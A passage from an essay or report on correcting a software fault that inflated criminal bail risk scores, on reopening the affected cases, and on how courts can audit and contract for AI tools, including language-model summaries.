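7. Correction or reopening. Staff correct the entries, recalculate the 120 scores and send each new score to the judge and both sides. People in jail come first.
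8. Report. The court tells the supplier of the case-management software, which can warn other courts that installed the same update, and the provider of the score. They need a description of the fault and some made-up test records, but no defendants' names.

The recalculation in step 7 gives this result:

| Points from the other three answers | People | Score on file | Correct score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
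| 0 | 33 | 3 | 0 | Below the threshold both times |
| 1 to 3 | 78 | 4 to 6 | 1 to 3 | Wrongly rated as high risk |
| 4 or 5 | 9 | 7 or 8 | 4 or 5 | High risk both times |

The search takes an afternoon with a good log. Without one, an officer would have to open all 420 records, which would take 105 hours at perhaps 15 minutes each. She would also be using a live database in which many charges had changed since the hearing. The search should also cover any other system that receives the same field, such as one that sets how closely officers supervise people after release.

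It is debatable whether the AI Act would require a report to the authority here. The score worked as its provider designed it to, and the fault was in a program the court wrote to supply the inputs, so the court could argue that the high-risk system itself presented no risk. But the wrong entries helped send people to jail, so it is safer to report the fault and let the authority decide.

The court can close the alarm once it has changed the program to return "unknown" for unrecognised codes and arranged to rerun a set of old cases after every update. It should also start a monthly drift test, which would probably have caught this fault at the end of March, after about 20 wrong entries instead of 120.

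### Cases that are already over

The score wrongly rated 78 people as high risk. Judges released 46 of them anyway, 19 under conditions such as weekly reporting, and jailed the other 32. Of those 32, 9 are still in jail, 14 have since gone home, and 9 have pleaded guilty.

Bail decisions are provisional, so the nine in jail can have a new hearing within a day or two. The 19 with bail conditions come next. The court has little left to reopen for the 14 who have gone home, but it owes them an explanation and a corrected record. In some countries they may also be able to claim compensation.

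The nine guilty pleas are the hardest cases to resolve. Courts have good reasons to treat convictions as final, since witnesses forget, victims want the matter to end, and nobody could rely on a judgment that was always open to revision. The score also played no part in the pleas themselves. But people who can go home sooner by pleading guilty have a strong reason to do so, and these nine might already have been at home if the entry had been right. A fair compromise is to notify each person's lawyer, run the time limit for an application from that notice rather than from the conviction, and have a different judge decide whether a correct score would probably have led to release. If the original judge were asked whether the score mattered, nobody could test the answer, which was also the problem in Loomis's case.

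Courts have dealt with much larger numbers. In 2017 the highest court of Massachusetts faced more than 20,000 drug cases involving Annie Dookhan, a state chemist who had faked test results. It ordered prosecutors to drop every case they could not or would not retry and to notify the remaining defendants, but declined to throw out all the cases at once. Prosecutors dropped more than 21,000. This approach is suitable when checking each case would take years, and it puts the burden on the state, whose employee caused the damage.

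A fault in a language model's inputs takes more work to trace, because nobody can recalculate a ruling. If text extraction lost lines in 300 civil cases, the court could restore the text, run each summary again several times and have a lawyer look for facts that appear only in the new versions. Most of the lost lines will be page footers and similar text. If a lost line bears on a disputed issue, the court should tell both parties. The case for letting the judgment stand is stronger here than in the bail cases, since the winning side is usually a private party who has relied on the judgment and did nothing wrong. Reopening makes sense if the lost text would probably have changed the result and the losing side had no fair chance to notice the loss earlier. A plaintiff who received the list of inputs and the extracted text before the ruling had that chance, so courts that disclose them have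 less reason to reopen cases later.

### Small courts and their suppliers

Like the single judge described above, a court with 20 scored cases a month would need nearly eight months to detect a fault that a court with 200 could find in one month. It also pays more for each case it monitors, because writing a drift test takes as long for 20 cases as for 2,000. Ten such courts that use the same software could share an analyst, whom none of them could afford alone. Even without an analyst, a small court can keep the log, read the inputs back to both sides and give lawyers a phone number to call.

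Dependence on a provider is harder to fix. Hilborne quotes Byrom, who calls the English trend "delegation by default" and attributes it to tight budgets, the disappointing results of a £1 billion reform programme and the speed of progress in generative AI. CEPEJ's catalogue is more reassuring, with public bodies running most of the tools while companies and universities play a supporting role. Both accounts can be true, since a ministry can run a tool that sends every request to a private company's model. The Deccan Herald article similarly argues that courts are less able to audit "AI wrappers", which are products built on another company's language model.

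After an alarm, the court may find that the provider has no obligation to help. Byrom notes that Microsoft advises against using Copilot in ways that could affect a person's legal status or rights. If Copilot lost a page of a custody file, Microsoft could cite that advice, even though the judge was using a version that her judiciary had approved. The contract should therefore require the provider to give the court access to logs, warn it before a model changes, and answer fault reports by a deadline. It should also let the court suspend the tool without paying for it and use the previous version during an investigation. A large company has little reason to accept such terms from one county court, but may accept them from a national ministry that buys for every court.

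Courts also need an incentive to look for faults, because finding them can mean repeating hearings. Caputo proposes a standard for American government agencies called "deference to audit", under which judges would defer more readily to an agency that had audited its AI systems properly. Appeal courts could treat lower courts the same way. If a court had compared its inputs with their sources in the past year and published the error rate, a party alleging a wrong input would have to produce some evidence of it. If the court had never checked, it would have to prove that the input was right.
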